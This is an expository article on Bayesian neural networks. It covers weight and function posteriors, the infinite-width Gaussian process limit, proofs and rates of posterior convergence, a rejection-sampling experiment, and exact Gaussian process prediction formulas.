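# Bayesian neural networks: inference over weights, inference over functions, and what infinite width makes tractable

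## Weights, functions and the two posteriors

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. The Bayesian approach, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed in the 1990s, starts with a distribution over all settings, updates it on the training data using Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of the networks that remain plausible. The average is more uncertain where those networks disagree.

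Nobody can compute the exact posterior distribution over the weights of a network of useful size. But the weights matter only through the function they produce, and the posterior over functions can be much simpler, especially when the network is very wide.

### The model and Bayes' rule

Take a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers, where layer $l$ has $d^l$ units (its width) and the input $x$ has $d^0$ numbers. The first layer computes $f^1(x) = W^1 x + b^1$, and every later layer computes

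$$f^{l+1}(x) = W^{l+1}\,\phi(f^l(x)) + b^{l+1}.$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of biases, and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity applied to each unit separately, such as tanh or the ReLU, $\max(0,u)$. The last layer, called the readout layer, is linear in the final hidden units and outputs $f(x) = f^{L+1}(x)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together, and $f_\theta$ for the function they define.

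The prior is the distribution over $\theta$ before any data arrive. The usual choice makes every parameter an independent Gaussian with mean zero:

$$W^l_{ij} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^{l-1}}\right), \qquad b^l_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_b^2).$$

The variance of a weight shrinks as the layer feeding it grows, so that a sum over many units keeps a steady size.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed targets given the network. In regression, one usually assumes that each target $y_i$ is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which makes the likelihood proportional to $\exp\{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - f_\theta(x_i))^2\}$. In classification, a softmax turns the outputs into class probabilities, and the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the observed labels. In both cases, the likelihood depends on $\theta$ only through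 the network's outputs at the training inputs.

Write $X$ for the training inputs, $Y$ for the targets and $D$ for the two together. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(Y \mid \theta, X)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(Y \mid \theta', X)\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

The left-hand side is the weight posterior, or parameter-space posterior.

### Why the weight posterior is hard to compute

The numerator is easy to compute by running the network once over the data and multiplying the resulting likelihood by a Gaussian density. The denominator is an integral over every weight. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 50 units already has 151 parameters, so a grid with ten points along each axis would need $10^{151}$ evaluations. Practical networks have millions of parameters or more. Because the weights enter the likelihood through nonlinearities, the integral has no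 general closed-form solution.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the denominator. It simulates a walk through weight space whose long-run distribution is the posterior, and each step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, in which the denominator cancels. However, the walk can take a long time. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran such a chain on a network with 239,370 parameters and 45,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Five hundred iterations took 11 days on one graphics processor. Even small problems can be slow. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, needed 44 hours on ten processor cores to draw two million samples for a regression on 100 data points, using a network with three hidden layers of 50 units.

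Faster hardware shortens such runs, but the posterior still has an awkward shape. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does flipping the sign of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. A single hidden layer of 50 tanh units therefore has $50! \times 2^{50}$, or about $3 \times 10^{79}$, equivalent versions of almost every weight setting. The prior above treats all hidden units alike and is symmetric around zero, so the posterior density is the same at every version, and a peak at one implies a peak at all the others. ReLU units have a continuous symmetry, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. Varying $c$ traces a curve in weight space along which the likelihood is constant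 and only the prior varies.

The weight posterior can also have separate peaks for different functions that fit the data. MacKay's early method put one Gaussian around one peak, and Neal concludes that this does not capture the true posterior very well. Ignoring the $3 \times 10^{79}$ copies of a peak does not affect predictions, however, because all the copies make the same ones.

### Why predictions need only the function posterior

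The map from weights to functions is thus many-to-one. Any distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions: draw $\theta$, and look at $f_\theta$. Applied to the weight posterior, this gives the function posterior, or function-space posterior. For a set $B$ of functions,

$$P_{f \mid D}(B) = P_{\theta \mid D}\big(\{\theta : f_\theta \in B\}\big).$$

The weight posterior determines the function posterior, but one cannot in general go back.

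Little of practical interest gets lost on the way, because a prediction never needs the weights. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, showed this in a few lines. The prediction for a target $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$ is an average over the weight posterior,

$$p(y_* \mid D) = \int p(y_* \mid f_\theta(x_*))\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Now substitute Bayes' rule for $p(\theta \mid D)$. The integrand becomes $p(y_* \mid f_\theta(x_*))\, p(Y \mid f_\theta(X))\, p(\theta)$, divided by the constant $p(Y)$. Apart from the prior, $\theta$ appears only through the output at $x_*$ and the outputs at the $n$ training inputs. So one can group together all the weight settings that produce the same $n+1$ numbers and add up their prior probability:

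$$p(y_* \mid D) = \frac{1}{p(Y)} \iint p(y_* \mid f_*)\, p(Y \mid f_X)\, p(f_*, f_X)\, df_*\, df_X.$$

The integral now involves the joint prior over $n+1$ function values instead of the weights, so its dimension no longer depends on the size of the network.

A second reason to work with functions is that they let us compare networks of different sizes. A network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units has 301 parameters, and the same network with 1,000 units has 3,001, so their priors over weights are defined on different spaces and can't be compared directly. But both networks define functions from numbers to numbers. Grosse (2021) therefore argues in *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization* that taking a limit of models with different parameter spaces requires working in function space. Neal (1994) objected more fundamentally in *Priors for Infinite Networks* that a prior over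 weights has no direct meaning, and that what matters is the prior over functions that follows from it.

For a finite network, unfortunately, the joint prior $p(f_*, f_X)$ has no simple formula either. It gets one in the limit of infinite width.

### Gaussian processes and Neal's limit

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two things specify it completely: a mean function $\mu(x) = \mathbb E[f(x)]$, which is zero throughout what follows, and a kernel

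$$K(x,x') = \mathbb E\big[(f(x)-\mu(x))(f(x')-\mu(x'))\big],$$

the covariance between the values at two inputs. Any symmetric function will do as a kernel so long as the matrix of its values at every finite set of inputs is positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of function values gets a negative variance. A common example is $K(x,x') = s^2 \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$. Under this kernel nearby inputs have nearly equal function values, inputs much further apart than $\ell$ are almost independent, and the random functions are smooth. If the noise is Gaussian too, conditioning such a process on data takes only linear algebra.

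Neal's observation was that a very wide Bayesian neural network is, before it meets any data, a Gaussian process. The argument, which also appears in his book as Neal (1996), *Priors for Infinite Networks*, goes as follows. A network with one hidden layer of $H$ units and a single output computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \phi(u_j \cdot x + a_j).$$

All parameters are independent with mean zero, and the pairs $(u_j, a_j)$ have the same distribution for every unit. Since $v_j$ has mean zero and is independent of $h_j(x)$, the output has mean zero. In the covariance all the cross terms between different units vanish, which leaves

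$$\mathbb E[f(x)f(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + H \sigma_v^2\, \mathbb E[h(x)h(x')].$$

With a fixed readout variance $\sigma_v^2$ this would grow without bound as $H$ grows. If $\sigma_v^2$ fell faster than $1/H$, the hidden layer would fade away and leave only the bias. Setting $\sigma_v^2 = \sigma_w^2/H$ keeps the covariance constant. Now take any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and consider the vector $(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k))$. Apart from the Gaussian bias it is a sum of $H$ independent random vectors with the same distribution, and by the multivariate central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as $H \to \infty$. This holds for every finite set of inputs, which is just the definition of a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

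$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb E\big[\phi(u \cdot x + a)\,\phi(u \cdot x' + a)\big].$$

The expectation in this formula has to be worked out separately for each nonlinearity, and Williams did so for two of them. For the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, the expectation is an arcsine of a normalised inner product of the two inputs. When both inputs have large norm, it is close to $1 - 2\alpha/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them, so inputs in opposite directions get strongly anticorrelated values.

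In the infinite-width limit, each readout weight goes to zero, and no single hidden unit matters. If the network has several outputs, they also become independent. Any two outputs share all their hidden units, but their covariance is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent.

The central limit theorem requires terms with finite variance. If the readout weights have a suitably scaled heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, a limit still exists, but it is not Gaussian, and some individual hidden units keep a visible effect on the function. The argument also requires the hidden units' contributions to be independent. Williams pointed out that they are no longer independent if $\sigma_v^2$ is unknown and integrated over a prior, so the argument for a Gaussian limit applies only to fixed variances.

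"Becomes Gaussian" has a precise meaning here, weak convergence. A sequence of distributions $P_n$ converges weakly to $P$ if

$$\int h \, dP_n \to \int h \, dP \quad \text{for every bounded continuous function } h.$$

Weak convergence requires expectations to converge only for bounded continuous functions, so means and variances may not converge. For example, let $P_n$ put probability $1 - 1/n$ on the value 0 and $1/n$ on the value $n$. This sequence converges weakly to a point mass at 0, yet the mean of $P_n$ is 1 for every $n$.

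### Deep networks

With more hidden layers, one can apply the same argument again and again. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, let the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, so that the input to each new layer is already a Gaussian process. The kernel begins with the plain inner product of the inputs,

$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \frac{x \cdot x'}{d^0},$$

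and each hidden layer transforms it by

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb E\big[\phi(z)\phi(z')\big],$$

where $(z,z')$ is a pair of zero-mean Gaussians with variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. After $L$ steps this gives the kernel of the output. The result is the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. However many weights the layers have, each step needs just three numbers per pair of inputs and a two-dimensional integral. For ReLU the integral has a closed form, and for other nonlinearities Lee and colleagues tabulate it numerically.

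For example, in a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, two perpendicular inputs, each with $\|x\|^2 = d^0$, have correlation 0 under $K^0$. The recursion raises their correlation to $1/\pi$, about 0.32, after one hidden layer and to about 0.49 after two. The correlation approaches 1 as depth increases, so under the prior an extremely deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for any two inputs of equal length. The depth, the nonlinearity and the two variances determine this behaviour before any training targets are used.

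Taking the layers to infinity one at a time is convenient but doesn't match how networks are built. If all layers are wide but finite, the inputs to the second hidden layer's units are only approximately Gaussian and only approximately independent, since they all depend on the same units below. These errors could accumulate with depth. Matthews and colleagues proved that the output still converges weakly to the same Gaussian process when all the hidden layers grow together, even at different rates. Their proof replaces independence with exchangeability (reordering the units leaves their joint distribution unchanged) and uses a 1958 central limit theorem for exchangeable variables. It requires a continuous nonlinearity that grows at most linearly, $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$, as all the common ones do. It considers only a countable set of inputs, so it does not settle whether the limiting functions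 are continuous.

They also measured the convergence by comparing 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the Gaussian process at ten random four-dimensional inputs, using a distance between samples called maximum mean discrepancy. The distance shrank as width increased at every depth they tried, and at a given width it was larger for deeper networks.

Every hidden layer has to grow in width for the network's limit to be a Gaussian process. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) proved in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* that if one layer stays narrow, the limit is a composition of Gaussian processes, one feeding into the next. This composition is generally not Gaussian, and its outputs stay dependent on one another.

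### Two parametrisations

The prior above, with weight variance $\sigma_w^2/d^{l-1}$, is the standard parametrisation. One can define the same random function in another way: give every weight variance 1 and multiply by the missing factor when computing the layer,

$$f^{l+1}(x) = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{d^l}}\, \Omega^{l+1} \phi(f^l(x)) + b^{l+1}, \qquad \Omega^{l+1}_{ij} \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

This is the NTK parametrisation, named after the neural tangent kernel, a tool for studying gradient descent in wide networks. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) note in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the prior over functions is the same under both parametrisations. But the distributions over individual weights differ. As the width grows, a weight in the standard parametrisation converges weakly to a point mass at zero, while an NTK weight remains a standard Gaussian.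 Claims that the weights of a wide network "go to zero" or "stay where they are" therefore depend on the parametrisation, while claims about functions do not.

### KL divergence, and what the prior leaves open

The other measure of closeness in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions with densities $q$ and $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \int q(\theta) \log \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

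The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is zero only when the two distributions agree, generally changes when they are swapped, and is infinite when $Q$ gives positive probability to a set that has zero probability under $P$. Convergence in KL divergence is much stricter than weak convergence. For example, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/n$ converges weakly to a point mass at zero, but its KL divergence from that point mass is infinite for every $n$.

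In high dimensions the two can differ in a subtler way. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means are $m$ apart is $m^2/2$, and the divergences add over independent weights. If we shift each of $H$ independent standard Gaussian weights by $1/\sqrt H$, any fixed number of them become indistinguishable from their unshifted versions as $H$ grows, but the KL divergence over all $H$ weights is $1/2$ for every $H$.

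All the limits so far concern networks before conditioning on any data. In his lecture course *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Neal (2012) followed the Gaussian limit with a slide headed "OK, Nice Prior, But What About the Posterior...?" Convergence of the priors does not guarantee convergence of the posteriors. For example, suppose the $n$-th prior gives probability $1 - 1/n$ to the function that is 0 everywhere and $1/n$ to the function that is 1 everywhere. These priors converge weakly to a prior that gives the zero function probability 1. If we then observe the value 1 at some input, without noise, the posterior for every finite $n$ gives probability 1 to the constant function 1. Under the limiting prior, the observation has probability zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Extending the Gaussian limit to posteriors therefore also requires an assumption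 about the likelihood.

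## The output posterior of a very wide network

In 2020 Hron and colleagues proved that if the priors over functions converge weakly as a network widens, the exact posteriors over functions converge weakly to the posterior given by conditioning the limiting prior on the same data. Their proof assumes a condition on the likelihood that the usual choices for regression and classification satisfy. Until then the evidence was experimental. Matthews and colleagues, for instance, found that the predictions of finite Bayesian networks agreed very closely with those of Gaussian processes in some cases. But they sampled their networks with Markov chains, and it is hard to verify that a chain has reached the exact posterior.

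### The theorem and its assumption

Take a sequence of ever wider networks. Let $P_n$ be the prior over functions of the $n$-th network, $P$ the weak limit of these priors, and $f(X)$ the list of a function's values at the training inputs. The theorem has four conditions:

- The targets depend on the weights only through $f(X)$. Once we know the network's outputs at the training inputs, the weights carry no further information about the targets.
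- The likelihood is one fixed function $\ell(f(X))$, the same at every width.
- $\ell$ is continuous and bounded.
- The average likelihood under the limiting prior, $Z = \int \ell(f(X))\, dP(f)$, is greater than zero.

The conclusion is that $P_n(\cdot \mid D)$ converges weakly to $P(\cdot \mid D)$.

The Gaussian likelihood meets all four conditions. It is continuous and bounded, and it is positive for every function, so its average is positive under any prior. It also doesn't depend on the width, as long as the noise variance $\sigma^2$ doesn't. The softmax likelihood for classification is also continuous and positive, and it is bounded by 1.

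The theorem assumes that the priors converge, regardless of how this is proved, so it covers convolutional, residual and attention networks as well as fully connected ones, wherever a limit for the prior is known. The limiting prior does not have to be Gaussian. For example, the prior of a network with one narrow layer converges to a composition of Gaussian processes, and its posterior converges to the posterior of that composition. Even when the limiting prior is Gaussian, the limiting posterior is generally Gaussian only if the likelihood is Gaussian too, and in classification the likelihood is not Gaussian.

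### The proof

Let $h$ be any bounded continuous function of $f$. The posterior has density $\ell(f(X))/Z_n$ with respect to the prior, where $Z_n = \int \ell(f(X))\, dP_n(f)$. The posterior average of $h$ is therefore a ratio of two averages over the prior:

$$\int h(f)\, dP_n(f \mid D) = \frac{\int h(f)\,\ell(f(X))\, dP_n(f)}{\int \ell(f(X))\, dP_n(f)}.$$

The denominator $Z_n$ converges to $Z$ because the priors converge weakly and $\ell(f(X))$ is a bounded continuous function of $f$. The numerator converges to its value under $P$ for the same reason, since $h(f)\,\ell(f(X))$ is also bounded and continuous. Since $Z > 0$, the ratio converges to the ratio of the limits, which is the average of $h$ under $P(\cdot \mid D)$. This holds for every bounded continuous $h$, so the posteriors converge weakly to $P(\cdot \mid D)$.

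The argument uses all of these conditions. If the likelihood depended on the weights in some other way, the posterior over functions would not have this simple density. If $\ell$ changed with $n$, the integrand would change along with the prior, and weak convergence alone would not determine the limit. If $\ell$ were not continuous and bounded, weak convergence would not guarantee that the integrals converge.

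The earlier counterexample with two constant functions, 0 and 1, fails two of the conditions: its noiseless likelihood is discontinuous and averages to zero under the limiting prior. Now add Gaussian noise with variance 0.01, and scale the likelihood so that a perfect fit gets 1. The zero function then gets $e^{-50}$ instead of 0, and the posterior probability of the constant function 1, which has prior probability $1/n$, becomes

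$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-50}}.$$

This goes to zero as $n$ grows, as the theorem requires, but it falls to one half only when $n$ reaches about $5 \times 10^{21}$. When $n$ is a million, the posterior is still almost entirely on the function that the limit rules out. The theorem guarantees convergence, but we need a separate argument to establish how wide a network must be before the limit describes it.

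### Why the weights drop out

Both integrals in the proof are over functions, so we never need to know the weight posterior, whose dimension grows with $n$. The weights matter only because they define the prior $P_n$, and the central limit theorem already gives the limit of that prior. At finite width, the posterior over functions is still the one that the exact weight posterior induces, with no approximation. Hron and colleagues also studied the weights themselves, where limits are much harder to interpret.

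How strongly the posterior is known to converge depends on what has been proved about the prior. Matthews and colleagues proved that the prior converges for the function's values at a countable set of inputs. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) proves the stronger result that, under suitable assumptions on the nonlinearity, the network converges as a random continuous function to a limit that is also continuous. Evaluating a continuous function at the training inputs is a continuous operation, so the proof above works unchanged in this setting. The proof then also covers quantities that depend on infinitely many inputs, such as the function's largest value on an interval.

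### Means and variances

The predictive mean at a new input $x_*$ is the posterior average of $f(x_*)$, and the variance also involves the average of $f(x_*)^2$. Neither function is bounded, so the theorem does not cover them. The earlier example of weak convergence without convergence of the mean also applies to posteriors. Suppose that, under the prior, $f(x_*)$ equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the outputs at the training inputs. The posterior of $f(x_*)$ is then the same as its prior, so the predictive mean is 1 for every $n$, while the mean of the limit is 0.

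Hron and colleagues fill this gap with a corollary. Let $h$ be continuous, possibly unbounded, and suppose that its average absolute value converges under the prior:

$$\int |h|\, dP_n \to \int |h|\, dP < \infty.$$

Then, under the conditions of the theorem, the posterior average of $h$ also converges, because convergence of the average absolute value prevents probability from escaping to infinity as it did in the example. One can choose a cutoff $c$ so that the part of the average where $|h| > c$ is as small as one likes for all large $n$ at once. Multiplying by the likelihood increases this part by at most a factor of the likelihood's maximum, so it stays small under the posterior.

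The condition holds for a network with one hidden layer and the usual Gaussian prior, because the prior mean of $f(x_*)^2$ equals $K(x_*, x_*)$ at every width. The predictive mean and variance therefore both approach those of the infinite-width limit. Checking the condition for deeper networks requires separate results on the moments of the prior.

The corollary is unnecessary for predictions that are posterior averages of bounded continuous functions. These include predicted class probabilities, which average a softmax output between 0 and 1, and the predictive density at a given target under Gaussian noise.

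### A test with exact posterior samples

To test the theorem, Hron and colleagues needed samples from the exact posterior of a finite network. They used rejection sampling, which works as follows:

1. Draw all the weights from the prior.
2. Run the network on the training inputs and compute the likelihood $\ell(f_\theta(X))$, scaled so that it is never greater than 1.
3. Keep the weights with probability $\ell(f_\theta(X))$, and otherwise discard them.

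The density of the accepted weights is proportional to the prior density times the probability of accepting them, and that product is the numerator of Bayes' rule. The accepted draws are therefore exact, independent samples from the weight posterior, unlike successive states of a Markov chain, which are generally dependent.

The networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers and the error function as the nonlinearity. The noise variance was 0.01. For each of four widths, Hron and colleagues drew two million networks from the prior:

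| Width | Networks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

They then compared the mean and covariance of the surviving functions with those of the limiting Gaussian process at 100 equally spaced inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Both came closer to the limit as the width grew, until the plotted predictions were indistinguishable. Infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent gave clearly different predictions.

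The probability of keeping a draw is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is $Z_n$, the denominator in the proof. The shares in the last column of the table therefore estimate $Z_n$, and they level off as they should. The final two counts differ by about two standard errors, so most of the change had already happened by width 100.

The test also cannot detect a gap between the network and its limit smaller than about 1% of the posterior standard deviation, which is the standard error of a predictive mean with 8,596 samples.

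Rejection sampling breaks down on larger datasets because $Z_n$ collapses. Suppose the prior variance of an output is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and we observe the target 0. The average likelihood of this one observation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 1}} \approx 0.1,$$

and a target further from zero makes it smaller. If the outputs at different inputs are independent under the prior, each observation multiplies the share of surviving draws by another tenth. Two or three such observations would produce a share like the 0.43% above. With ten of them, two million draws would yield about 0.0002 survivors on average, and collecting 8,596 would take around $10^{14}$ draws. Correlation between the outputs helps, because a function that fits one point is then more likely to fit its neighbours, but the share still shrinks quickly as the data accumulate. The experiment therefore confirms the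 theorem on a very small problem.

### How fast the posterior converges

A statement about speed needs a distance between distributions. Much of this literature uses the Wasserstein distance,

$$W_p(Q, R) = \inf\, \mathbb E\big[\|U - V\|^p\big]^{1/p},$$

where the infimum is over all ways of constructing $U$ with distribution $Q$ and $V$ with distribution $R$ together. It measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If $W_1$ is small, the means are close, because they can differ by at most $W_1$.

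Let $H$ be the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The central limit theorem suggests an error of order $1/\sqrt H$, and Basteri and Trevisan (2024), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, proved a $W_2$ bound of this order for the prior at any finite set of inputs. Their simulations converged faster. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights Are Very Close to Gaussian Processes*, explained the difference by improving the bound to order $1/H$, provided the limiting kernel matrices at those inputs are invertible.

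The gain comes from the Gaussian readout weights. Fix the hidden layers and let only the readout layer vary. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are then exactly Gaussian, whatever the width, with a covariance matrix $A$ that depends on the hidden weights. Since $A$ is an average over the hidden units, it fluctuates around the limiting kernel $K$ by about $1/\sqrt H$. For a single input, expanding the characteristic function of the output gives

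$$\mathbb E\big[e^{itf}\big] = \mathbb E\big[e^{-t^2 A/2}\big] \approx e^{-t^2 K/2}\left(1 - \frac{t^2}{2}\,\mathbb E[A - K] + \frac{t^4}{8}\,\mathbb E\big[(A-K)^2\big]\right).$$

In a network with one hidden layer, the mean of $A$ is exactly $K$, so the first correction is zero, while in deeper networks it is of order $1/H$. The second correction is the square of a fluctuation of size $1/\sqrt H$, so it is also of order $1/H$. The fluctuations themselves are larger, but they cancel in the average.

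The kernel matrix is not invertible when the function's values at some inputs determine its value at another. For example, a network with one input, one hidden layer and a quadratic nonlinearity can only produce quadratic polynomials, so its values at three inputs determine its value at any fourth. If the nonlinearity is continuous and not a polynomial, and the biases are random, the matrix is invertible whenever the inputs are distinct. Without invertibility, Trevisan's bound weakens to $1/\sqrt H$. He left open whether the faster rate requires invertibility.

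Trevisan also gave the first bound for posteriors. It covers the outputs at a finite set of training and test inputs together, and it requires a likelihood that is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant. Under these conditions, once the network is wide enough,

$$W_1\big(P_H(\cdot \mid D),\, P(\cdot \mid D)\big) \le \frac{c}{H}$$

if the kernel matrices are invertible on the combined set of inputs, and $c/\sqrt H$ otherwise. Here $P_H$ is the prior of the network with width $H$, and $c$ does not depend on $H$. The proof follows the same ratio of integrals as before, but keeps track of the errors. The limit on the slope is needed because Wasserstein distance allows probability to move a little, and a steep likelihood could change a lot over that small distance. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and one observation, the steepest slope is about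 $0.61/\sigma$, so precise measurements make the constant worse.

Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, removed the Lipschitz condition by using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They assumed that the widths of all hidden layers grow in proportion and that the kernel matrices are invertible. For a bounded continuous likelihood with maximum $M$, they proved

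$$d_{TV}\big(P_H(\cdot \mid D),\, P(\cdot \mid D)\big) \le \frac{C M}{Z}\left(1 + \frac{M}{Z_H}\right)\frac{1}{H},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the width. This bound controls the probability of any event, such as the output at a test input exceeding a threshold, but it does not control predictive means. For the prior, the rate $1/H$ is the best possible, since the distance also has a lower bound of that order.

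### Other priors

These results fix the prior variances in advance. In *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks*, Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan (2025) inferred one of them from the data. They gave the readout layer and the noise a common unknown variance with an inverse-gamma prior. For each value of the variance, the limiting posterior is Gaussian. Averaging over the plausible values mixes narrow and broad Gaussians. This produces a Student-t process, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian process. Its degrees of freedom increase with the number of training points, so its tails become closer to Gaussian. The spread of the predictions also depends on the observed targets, whereas with a Gaussian process and fixed noise it depends only on the inputs.

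Caporali and colleagues proved a $W_1$ bound of order $1/\sqrt H$ under restrictions on the inverse-gamma prior. They also ran Markov chains on networks with two hidden layers and widths from 1 to 128, and found that the posteriors approached the Student-t limit, but more slowly than fixed-variance posteriors approached the Gaussian limit. They attributed this to larger constants in the bound and, in part, to their sampling procedure.

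The cancellation behind the $1/H$ rate fails if the weights are not Gaussian, because the output is then not exactly Gaussian even when the hidden layers are fixed. For such priors, Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a bound of order $1/\sqrt H$ in total variation, assuming Gaussian biases and first-layer weights and a smooth, bounded nonlinearity. Their bound applies to the output at a single input, so it does not yet give a bound for posterior predictions, which depend on the training and test inputs jointly.

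### The size of the dataset

All these rates hold for a fixed dataset, and the constants can hide a strong dependence on it. The factor $1/Z$ in Celli and Peccati's bound is one source. Its origin is easy to see in total variation distance. Suppose two priors differ by $\delta$, and the likelihood lies between 0 and $M$. For any event, the integrals of the likelihood over that event differ by at most $M\delta$, and so do the two normalisers. Dividing by the normaliser $Z$ of either prior shows that the posteriors differ by at most

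$$\frac{2M\delta}{Z}.$$

In the example with two constant functions, $\delta = 1/n$, $M = 1$ and $Z = e^{-50}$, so the bound is $2e^{50}/n$. This bound has the right order of magnitude, because the posterior stays far from its limit until $n$ is near $e^{50}$. The factor $1/Z$ therefore cannot be removed in general. For independent observations like those in the rejection-sampling calculation, $1/Z$ grows about tenfold with each observation. Real networks may converge much sooner than the bound guarantees, but with even a few dozen precise observations, the bound can be too large to be useful at any practical width.

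The distance between the priors can also grow with the number of inputs $N$. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) showed that the constant in Basteri and Trevisan's bound grows at most like $\sqrt N$ for networks with one hidden layer and polynomial nonlinearities. The bound on the prior is then of order $\sqrt{N/H}$, so it is informative only if the width $H$ grows at least as fast as $N$. Measuring the average error per input removes this growth, and Wiederhold and colleagues used that to bound the largest error over any compact set of inputs by a constant times $1/\sqrt H$. But a likelihood multiplies the contributions of all the training points, so a small error per input can still add up to a large change in the posterior.

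## When the limiting posterior can be computed

The convergence theorem identifies the limiting posterior but doesn't show how to calculate it. With $n$ training points, a prediction still requires integrals over at least $n$ dimensions. If the limiting prior and the noise are both Gaussian, linear algebra gives these integrals exactly. Most other cases require sampling, although the sampler can work with the network's outputs instead of its weights.

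### Gaussian noise

Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values at the $n$ training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a test input $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Under the prior, $f(x_*)$ and the noisy targets $Y$ are jointly Gaussian. The targets have covariance matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$, and their covariances with $f(x_*)$ are the entries of $k_*$. Conditioning a joint Gaussian on some of its coordinates gives another Gaussian, so $f(x_*)$ has posterior mean and variance

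$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} Y, \qquad s_*^2 = K(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the targets. The variance $s_*^2$ is the prior variance minus the part that the training data explain. This is the variance of the function value, so a new noisy observation has variance $s_*^2 + \sigma^2$.

For example, take a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, first-layer weights of variance 1 and readout weights of variance $2/H$. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $t$, the limiting kernel is

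$$K(t) = \frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi}.$$

Suppose there is one training point with target $y = 1$, and the noise variance is 0.1. The matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$ is then the single number 1.1. For a test input at 90 degrees to the training input, the kernel value is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$, which gives

$$\mu_* = \frac{0.318}{1.1} \approx 0.289, \qquad s_*^2 = 1 - \frac{0.318^2}{1.1} \approx 0.908.$$

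The same calculation at other angles gives:

| Angle | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 45° | 0.755 | 0.687 | 0.481 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.908 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observation does not change the prediction for the opposite input, $-x$. Without biases, every ReLU unit that is active at $x$ outputs zero at $-x$, so the two outputs depend on different readout weights. The target affects the posterior mean but not the variance, however unlikely the target was under the prior. If $y$ were 10 instead of 1, the mean at 90 degrees would be 2.89 and the variance would still be 0.908.

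The slowest step is solving linear systems with $K + \sigma^2 I$. The standard method, Cholesky factorisation, writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. This takes about $n^3/3$ operations and memory for $n^2$ numbers. With 45,000 training images, that is about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations and 16 gigabytes in double precision. After the factorisation, each predictive mean takes about $n$ further operations and each variance about $n^2$. A network with several outputs needs only one factorisation, because in the limit the outputs are independent and share a kernel.

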